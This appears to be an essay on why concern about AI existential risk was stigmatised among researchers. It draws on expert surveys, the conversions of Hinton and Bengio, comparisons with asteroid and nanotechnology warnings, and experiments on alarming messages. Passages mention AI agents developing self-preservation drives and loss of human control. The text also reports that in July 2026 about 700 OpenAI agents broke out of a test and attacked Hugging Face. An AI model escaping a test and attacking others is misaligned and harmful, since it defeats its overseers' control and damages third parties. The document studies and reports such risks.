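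An experiment could help to separate these effects. Researchers would read the same argument about AI risk with a Terminator picture, a quotation from Warwick, or neither, and then say whether they would want its author as a colleague. However, this would measure only current opinion. Krueger's labmates in Montreal could have seen the stories about CSER in the months before he met them, but he does not say in his account whether they had.

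## Surveys and changes of mind as AI came to seem nearer

Since 2012, several teams have surveyed AI researchers about their beliefs, which newspaper archives can't reveal. These surveys are the best available test of the idea that researchers dismissed AI existential risk because they thought human-level machines were very far off.

Andrew Ng put that idea plainly in 2015, when he ran AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said that there might be killer robots in the far future, but that he did not work on preventing them for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars may one day have too many people, but nobody has landed there yet.

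Ng's comparison to overcrowding on Mars is an argument about when to start work, and someone could accept it and still believe that advanced AI will eventually be very dangerous. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because settlers would take generations to fill Mars and would notice the crowding, whereas an intelligence explosion might leave no time to prepare. The comparison is also a joke at the expense of anyone who worries, and such jokes were easy to make because advanced AI seemed remote. Slate Star Codex quotes a Fusion article whose writer could "practically hear [Ng] facepalming" at Musk and Hawking.

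### Etzioni's survey of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to show that most experts were as relaxed as Ng. He had already given a different reason for not worrying. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him saying that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". This objection would apply however soon intelligent machines arrived.

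In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers it has honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The survey had one question. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the results as percentages, from which we can work out the numbers of people:

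| Answer | Share of replies | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the figures in MIT Technology Review that September. The headline was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

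Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as unworried, even though he was one of the people in the field best known for worrying about the risk. They pointed out that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They added that, by his logic, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

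Dafoe and Russell were right about the data. The survey is good evidence that senior researchers thought superintelligence was far off, but it contains no evidence that they thought it was safe. Their comparison with climate change is less convincing, because scientists can measure the warming and know which emissions cause it, whereas in 2016 nobody could be sure that safety research would apply to the machines people eventually built. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that eminent scientists can badly underestimate how soon a technology will arrive, but AI researchers had also made the opposite mistake of expecting advances much too soon.

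The remark in Etzioni's article that reveals most about stigma came from an anonymous AAAI fellow, who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump and accused him of scaremongering for a living. Etzioni apologised to Bostrom by email and said in print that he should not have quoted the remark. Believing that superintelligence was 50 years away would not alone have given the fellow a reason to make that comparison. The remark also suggests that Bostrom's sober manner did not protect him from the charge of sensationalism.

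Etzioni treated Bostrom as if he had predicted that superintelligence would arrive soon, although Bostrom had explicitly denied it. Warwick and Kurzweil had made such predictions, and critics may have learned from writers like them to expect every warning to come with a date. If so, the earlier publicity had a real but indirect effect. When Dafoe and Russell complained about the misreading, they did not mention Warwick or Kurzweil. They listed Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky as people who had warned about AI without calling it imminent.

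### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. It asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the dates of all the surveys.

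| Survey | Researchers (response rate) | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of extinction or something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061, or 45 years away | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2059, or 37 years away | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047, or 24 years away | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | 2042, or 18 years away | 10% |

If researchers gave the risk little weight mainly because AI seemed remote, their estimates of the danger should have risen as it came to seem nearer. The date by which they expected AI to arrive changed most between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed the same. That estimate doubled a year later, when the expected date moved by only five years.

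Researchers' estimates changed less than that doubling suggests. People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and in the latest survey 51% of researchers chose 10% or more. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been lower. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The forecast dates are not very reliable. For its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task, which it called high-level machine intelligence, and others when machines could do every human occupation. These events are nearly the same, since machines that can do every task can do every job. Yet the typical answer was 40 years for the tasks and 90 for the jobs. The researchers' estimates of the chance within 20 years were 10% for the tasks and 0.01% for the jobs. In the 2024 survey,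 the gap between the dates was still 56 years.

A researcher whose estimate moves by half a century when someone rewords the question does not have a firm belief about timelines. So "it's too far off" may have been more an answer researchers gave when pressed than a conclusion they had reached before dismissing the risk.

AI Impacts also asked researchers in 2016 which misunderstandings of AI lay behind people's fears. Seventy-four described at least one, and AI Impacts sorted their answers into categories, putting some answers in more than one. The three categories about overestimating AI or underestimating how far it still had to go came up 32 times. Fiction came up seven times and poor reporting five. There was no category for sensational academics. A complaint about Warwick might have gone under poor reporting or among the 12 answers marked "other", but such complaints can't have been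 common. But the question was about why other people were afraid, and a researcher might explain the public's fear one way and avoid the subject for another reason.

### What researchers would say in private

Surveys can also help distinguish stigma from disbelief. If researchers gave the risk some weight in anonymous answers while it was still awkward to discuss, disbelief can't fully explain why they said little about it in public.

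The earliest useful figures come from a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, when Krueger's labmates were looking at him as though he were crazy. The people surveyed included the hundred most cited living AI researchers, of whom 29 replied. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the 29 saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be either bad on balance or catastrophic for humanity. "Bad on balance" need not mean extinction, and the 71 who didn't reply may have been more dismissive. But at least some of the field's leaders were less confident in private that AI would turn out well than the public jokes implied.

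Better evidence comes from the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016. Two thirds of the researchers surveyed thought that the problem Russell described, of machines pursuing badly chosen goals, was at least moderately important. Nearly half wanted more safety research, while 11% thought there was already too much emphasis on it. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 50% chance that they would within thirty. The median researcher was therefore sceptical of a fast intelligence explosion, but people don't usually give a 10% chance to an idea they consider crackpot.

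Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large this kind of selection effect can be. The median answer from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% from the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Like de Garis's lecture audiences, people who attend such an event have already chosen to engage with the topic.

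To avoid this problem, AI Impacts described the topic in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid people to take part. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. The most useful check, described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, looked at researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5%. Some bias may remain, because recipients may have known that AI Impacts has ties to people who work on AI safety. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different concern, that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about how far AI can go.

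Although answers from people who had hardly considered the question are good evidence against bias, they are poor evidence of hidden worry. Someone who has never thought about extinction and writes "5%" may only mean "unlikely". Researchers answering the 2016 question also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. A researcher could give 5% on that assumption, expect such machines in 2061, and agree with Ng that nobody needed to work on the problem yet.

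The surveys suggest that outright disbelief was less common than the ridicule implied, and that many researchers had no settled view. They do not show a large group of frightened researchers hiding their fear. Researchers without a settled view could easily take their opinion from the tone of those around them. More than half of those asked in 2016 guessed that they did not disagree much with the typical researcher about timelines, although their answers varied enormously. If researchers misjudged their colleagues' views on timelines, they could also have overestimated how many colleagues found the worry ridiculous.

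In the 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. This difference could have led to a better test of whether long timelines caused the stigma. If they did, it should have been easier to raise existential risk in Asian laboratories. AI Impacts did not ask about embarrassment, so nobody knows whether it was.

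### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. He emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 replies, mostly from academics. Of these, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "too far away to be worth worrying about". He had defined AGI as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

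Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% of the sample apparently agreed with both statements. These respondents may have been thinking of nearer catastrophes, such as engineered diseases. Still, many people who thought AGI was remote did not consider concern about catastrophe foolish.

Field found that experts' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could always switch off. Others saw it as an agent that would develop drives such as self-preservation. Shorter timelines would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what AI is. An expert who sees AI as a tool can expect a very powerful one next year and not be alarmed, as Etzioni's remark about autonomy suggests.

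Field attributes some of the scepticism to unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that a machine with almost any goal will have reason to protect itself and gain resources, as the paperclip-maker does. Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risk, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Scepticism may also cause unfamiliarity, because people who find a subject silly tend not to read about it.

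In an experiment within his survey, Field gave each participant one of four texts at random: an excerpt by Russell, Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary Wired article that did not mention extinction. Participants rated their agreement with the same statements before and after reading. If dramatic warnings put researchers off, those who read Joy or Aschenbrenner should have become more dismissive than those who read Wired. He found no significant difference, although readers considered Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

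Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. It also measured agreement with claims, not willingness to be associated with the person making them.

The written comments contain a clearer sign of association. One participant complained that a forecast based on improvements in computing "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books". An earlier forecaster had made a later argument easier to dismiss, as the sensationalism explanation requires, but the forecaster was again Kurzweil and the complaint was about his reasoning. Another participant said the top misconception was that AGI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". None of the comments Field published mentions de Garis or Warwick.

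### The shift of 2014 and 2015

The mockery that Krueger remembers had mostly stopped by about 2016. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts that year still put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, and the predicted date barely changed over the next six years. In the earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, the average date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040. Stated timelines were therefore, if anything, longer in 2016 than when the mockery was at its worst, though this may be because AI Impacts used a more demanding definition. Even so, there is no sign that shorter timelines ended the mockery.

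Selman recalls that researchers changed their minds when machines began to see and hear, which could support the timelines explanation. People may become less sure that something is remote without changing their best guess of when it will happen, and they then have less reason to laugh at it. This is plausible, but the surveys before 2016 are too different from the later ones to test it.

Much else changed in those two years. By December 2014, Bostrom's new book and comments by Musk and Hawking had "the media buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers and advocates together at a conference in Puerto Rico, and Musk gave $10 million for safety research. DeepMind's founders signed the institute's open letter. They had already made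 an AI ethics board a condition of selling their company to Google, Slate Star Codex reports. One of them, Shane Legg, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought its risks would become practically important then.

The public warnings of that period were sensational. Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon, which was as lurid as anything Warwick said and reached far more people. Popular Science joked in response that AI researchers weren't installing "firewalled summoning chambers". Yet Krueger found the subject easier to raise in 2016 than in 2013, which suggests that lurid warnings weren't enough to make it disreputable.

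Musk could also pay for research, which de Garis and Warwick could not. A subject with grants, conferences and a famous patron is safer for a young researcher, even if the patron talks about demons. Link thought stigma required power, and power had begun to shift towards the people who were worried about AI. The episode therefore can't prove that Musk's language did no harm, but it does show that any harm was smaller than the combined benefit of money, endorsement and progress in AI, all of which arrived before large language models.

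### Hinton and Bengio

Two of the most important researchers in deep learning publicly changed their minds in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed they were that far off.

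Hinton changed his view because of what machines could now do, without needing a new theory of machine goals. He told MIT Technology Review that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that its learning method might be better than the brain's. Identical copies of a model can also share whatever one of them learns, which people can do only slowly, by talking. GPT-4's knowledge is weaker evidence than he suggested, since it was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

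Bengio gave a similar account to the US Senate in July 2023. He said he and other leading scientists had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. In an essay that August, he discussed how emotionally hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might be harmful.

In these accounts, neither man said that sensational warnings had kept him away from the subject or that more sober spokesmen had brought him to it. Their stated reasons are more credible than most because they changed their minds when those reasons no longer applied, and did so against their own interests as founders of the field. Bengio had also heard the arguments for about a decade from Krueger, a respectable advocate whom he knew well and debated at length, yet he became alarmed only when machines improved.

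Two famous converts can't speak for everyone, and both were explaining why they had begun to worry, not why others had been ridiculed. Bengio's remark about people who "read too much science fiction", as Krueger remembers it, suggests that the reason Bengio gave was not his only one in 2014. He may have been quick to blame science fiction because the danger seemed distant, in which case long timelines and films both contributed to his dismissal.

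### More alarm and less stigma

The years since 2023 offer a natural test of the sensationalism explanation. Alarming statements by credentialed people have become far more common, and some resemble de Garis's. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with twelve current and former laboratory employees, gives several examples. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, says that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss.

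In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10% and called the figure "ridiculously high". A 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, not far below de Garis's "gigadeath".

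In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that prominent researchers supported Coxon. One of them, Paul Christiano, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. If statements like Coxon's had made the subject disreputable, senior scientists should have backed away from it. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already publicly backed measures to pace development in July 2026, before Coxon spoke up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

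The intelligence explosion has also become a respectable topic for people who once doubted it. Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). So did Horvitz, who set up the AAAI panel whose members were sceptical of the idea in 2009. His involvement doesn't mean he thinks an explosion is likely, but the subject is clearly no longer confined to internet forums. Krueger, the student whose labmates thought he was crazy, co-wrote *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In that study, 20 of 25 leading researchers interviewed in 2025 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

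Sensational warnings alone are therefore not enough to create or maintain a stigma. They could still have done so in the 1990s, when there were no impressive AI systems to make them plausible. On this weaker version of the theory, de Garis was embarrassing because he was dramatic about machines that did not exist, and their absence contributed at least as much to the embarrassment as his drama did.

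The test has serious confounders. The people giving the warnings now build the most advanced systems, and AI companies are worth enormous sums, so critics can't dismiss them as outsiders who don't understand the technology. There have also been visible incidents, such as in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, says that the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before that summer. Yudkowsky and Soares published their alarming book during those two years. The incidents seem to have moved opinion more than either the alarm or the earlier fall in timelines.

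Not everyone has been persuaded. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers were most optimistic about faster AI development over the next five years, 34% about slower development, and 29% about the current pace. More were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%). Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost half of the 103 researchers whom the news site Cybernews surveyed in October 2026 expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. But only 7.8% thought it not at all plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

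Some of the ridicule remains too, though its target has changed. Field describes a debate in which people call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists", and Coxon felt he had to insist that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Russell had said much the same about senior researchers a decade earlier. If Coxon is right, even people who run AI companies still expect sounding alarmed to count against them.

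## What other fields and experiments show about alarming messages

Nobody can test how people would have reacted to AI risk without de Garis and Warwick's warnings in the 1990s, but asteroids and nanotechnology offer a comparison because they also drew sensational warnings. Scientists came to take the danger from asteroids seriously, whereas leading nanotechnologists disowned the warnings about their own field. Psychologists and political scientists have also run experiments on whether frightening messages put people off.

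### Asteroids and grey goo

Cosmic collisions had a more notorious spokesman than de Garis in the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky. In his bestseller *Worlds in Collision* (1950), he claimed that Venus began as a comet thrown out by Jupiter and caused the disasters in the Book of Exodus by passing close to the Earth. Astronomers were so angry that some threatened to boycott the publisher's textbooks, and the publisher handed the book over to a rival.

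One notorious writer did not make this subject disreputable for good. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported that clay from the end of the age of the dinosaurs contained unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had killed the dinosaurs. Many palaeontologists disagreed, but they argued about it in journals, and in 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

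Even after scientists knew about a prehistoric impact, worrying about another was not respectable, and astronomers who wanted to search for dangerous asteroids complained of a "giggle factor". Then, in July 1994, about twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth, that people could see through small telescopes. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. The search went ahead even though Hollywood released the disaster films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* that summer.

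Physical evidence can evidently overcome ridicule even while the sensational stories continue. We can't tell whether Velikovsky delayed the change in attitude, and the comet was not its only cause, since Congress had already asked NASA in 1990 to study the danger. Astronomers also had two advantages over people who worried about AI. They could count asteroids and calculate their orbits, and they were not accusing their colleagues of creating the danger.

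Warnings about nanotechnology fared worse. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that badly controlled ones might multiply until they consumed all life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Joy repeated the warning in *Wired* in 2000, just as the American government started a large programme of nanotechnology research. Most scientists in the programme were not trying to build anything like Drexler's machines.

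Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who had campaigned for the programme, became Drexler's best-known critic. He argued that a molecular machine could not put individual atoms in place, because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. In an exchange published in a chemistry magazine in December 2003, he wrote that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children". That same month, President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology.

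Smalley, a leading scientist, blamed sensational warnings for doing harm, much as the SSAISB's committee had blamed Warwick. But his technical objection applied to Drexler's hopes as much as to Drexler's fears. If the machines are impossible, they can neither cure diseases nor destroy the planet. Scientists also kept studying whether nanoparticles were poisonous, with government funding, so they did not avoid every discussion of danger. They disowned one grand prediction, which the public could easily confuse with their own work because both were called nanotechnology.

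### Protecting a field's reputation

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, gave a general account of this behaviour in 2018. He called scepticism politicised when people express it in public for some purpose other than improving understanding of the subject. The classic example is the tobacco companies, which began spreading doubt in the 1950s about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. Baum thought scientists might do something similar to protect their field's reputation and funding, and he named nanotechnology and AI as fields where grand predictions contrast with more modest everyday work.

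After the field's broken promises and funding cuts, AI researchers had a motive to play down grand predictions. Doing so protects the field even if the predictions are true. A researcher may also sincerely disbelieve them, and Baum accepted that one statement can have both motives.

Baum thought this kind of scepticism was less well documented than the corporate kind and apparently less common, and he found only "hints" of it in AI. One of his examples was a 2018 essay whose writer derided beliefs about superintelligence and urged readers to marvel at the skill of AI specialists instead. He thought much of the debate was constructive in tone, and he left open whether the sceptics were right.

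Baum also expected the motive to weaken during a boom, because researchers have less need to defend a field with real achievements and plenty of jobs. Krueger recalls that the mockery faded as deep learning took off, which fits this expectation, although much else changed in those years. On Baum's account, professors who make sensational claims are most unwelcome when their field is insecure, and those who are excitedly optimistic are nearly as unwelcome as those who predict doom.

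### Belief in the danger

An alarming message can change how likely people think a danger is, how much they trust the messenger, and whether they are willing to be associated with the subject, but only unwillingness to be associated with the subject is stigma.

Most experiments on alarming messages measure belief. The best-known evidence that alarm backfires comes from *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper on climate change by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They suggested that many people need to believe the world is just and orderly, and may deny a terrible forecast to protect that belief. People who heard de Garis predict billions of deaths could have reacted the same way.

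The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the first experiment. In it, 97 Berkeley undergraduates answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was, then read a news article about global warming. The article ended with apocalyptic consequences for half of them and with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce carbon emissions, for the other half. According to the association's *Global warming warnings can backfire*, those who read the hopeful ending were more open to believing in global warming. The dire ending increased scepticism only among students who believed strongly in a just world.

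In their second experiment, Feinberg and Willer asked 45 people to unscramble sentences. Half received reassuring sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" (Scientific American, *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*), while the others received sentences implying that justice often fails. Scepticism about climate change was 29% higher in the group with the reassuring sentences. But the experiment varied people's belief in justice, not the message, so it cannot show that a milder warning would have worked better.

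Feinberg and Willer came to think that these experiments were too small. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they and two colleagues wrote that the validity of the influential result needed reassessing, partly because public opinion had since shifted. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team published a much bigger study, which tested eleven ways to encourage concern about the climate and included 59,440 people in 63 countries. Frightening information increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12%, more than any other approach, rather than making them shy away from the subject. However, none of the eleven approaches made people work harder at a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

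Experiments on AI have not found that alarming messages backfire either. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. The frightening headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe.

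AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something similar, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. One argument was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The organisers called the poll "small and scrappy". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of a Harvard audience before and after Soares spoke in March 2026 about the book with perhaps the most alarming title in the field. Soares helped write the paper, and the study had no control group.

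| Study | Participants | Alarming message | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 7,800 Americans, in two of the three experiments | Headlines about existential risk | Up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
| AI Impacts | About 500 Americans, in the main poll | One of ten arguments for AI risk | Average estimate up about 1.3%; 20% of answers rose and 15% fell |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk* | 89 people at a public talk | The case that superintelligence would kill everyone | Average estimate up from 50.5% to 56.9% |
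| Field | 87 people with machine learning experience | Joy's article or Aschenbrenner's forecast | No significant difference from an ordinary article |

These effects are small. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. The poll's figure is also hard to interpret, because participants found the argument about music the third most compelling of the eleven. But the direction of the effects matters, because if alarming claims about AI automatically made people dismiss the danger, at least the large experiments should have found this.

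Alarm can fail to motivate people without making them more dismissive. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages about AI and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and campaigning, argue that people avoid reminders of death and find an AI takeover too remote from their own lives. But some message has to come last in such a ranking, so the result does not show that reading about extinction made anyone think less of the subject.

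### Trust in the speaker

Fewer researchers have studied how a warning affects the reputation of the person who gives it. In a 2017 experiment, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six social media posts by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a call for a particular policy. The scientist's credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations. The public seems to allow scientists more latitude than many of them fear, though calling for action differs from predicting billions of deaths.

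Famous speakers can also fail to help. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument that experts take extinction seriously did worse than any other. One reader of the results suggested that some participants may have trusted the experts and become less worried, because the argument gave 5% as an example of an expert's estimate, while participants' own average was 24% before they read anything.

In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the messaging consultancy Engagious describes testing scripts about AI risk on focus groups of American conservatives and liberals. The July 2026 script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face that summer. It reports a large persuasive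 effect and says that participants no longer saw the future dangers as "implausible cases of fearmongering".

The participants also brought up *2001*, *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, partly because the new script included an admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood. The story persuaded them anyway. Engagious published no figures and had also changed other parts of the script, so this is suggestive evidence at best. But the result resembles what happened after the comet hit Jupiter, when an event that people could see made an old warning easier to believe.

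Ordinary people who reject the risk don't seem to object mainly to the messengers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction. Those who disagreed often said that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% thought it would stay under our control. Like researchers' published objections, these are the reasons people were willing to give.

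### Willingness to be associated

Experiments on protest come closer to measuring stigma, because they test whether people identify with a movement. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had participants read about protesters who used moderate or extreme tactics for the same cause. Average identification with the movement was 2.70 after moderate protest, 2.48 after extreme protest and 2.28 after the most extreme protest. People supported the cause less because they felt they had less in common with the protesters. The graduate student on LessWrong thought Yudkowsky was having a very similar effect on support for work on existential risk.

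But an extreme group can also make a moderate one look better. In late 2022, Just Stop Oil climate activists disrupted traffic on the motorway around London. Surveys before and after the campaign found that the share of the British public supporting Friends of the Earth, a much milder environmental group, had risen from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more strongly with Friends of the Earth. But people who had felt little sympathy for the milder group tended to become less supportive of climate policies.

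De Garis may therefore have made Bostrom look reasonable by comparison, but only to people who could tell the two apart. Many AI researchers probably could not, since most had read little by either man.

Blocking a motorway is also much more provocative than writing a strange book. Members of the public have little to lose by supporting Friends of the Earth, but a doctoral student depends on a few people for a job, so even a slight fear of looking foolish may keep the student quiet. The AI experiments also measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, whereas British researchers heard about Warwick for years. The experiments all took place after the release of ChatGPT, when machines could already hold a conversation, and the same headlines might have seemed ridiculous in 1997.

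Expertise could make the reaction to a dramatic warning worse. A researcher who notices an exaggerated claim about computing power, which a general reader might miss, has a reason to distrust everything else the writer says. After reading one of Field's texts, a participant complained that it offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". At the Harvard event, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, and they may simply have found the counterarguments convincing.

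Field's experiment is the only one of these on people trained in machine learning, and it measured only belief. Researchers' behaviour outside experiments is also hard to interpret. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, read AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to take part because many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He was more likely objecting to the questions than avoiding association with the subject, since the survey was anonymous and he had sat on the AAAI panel in 2009.
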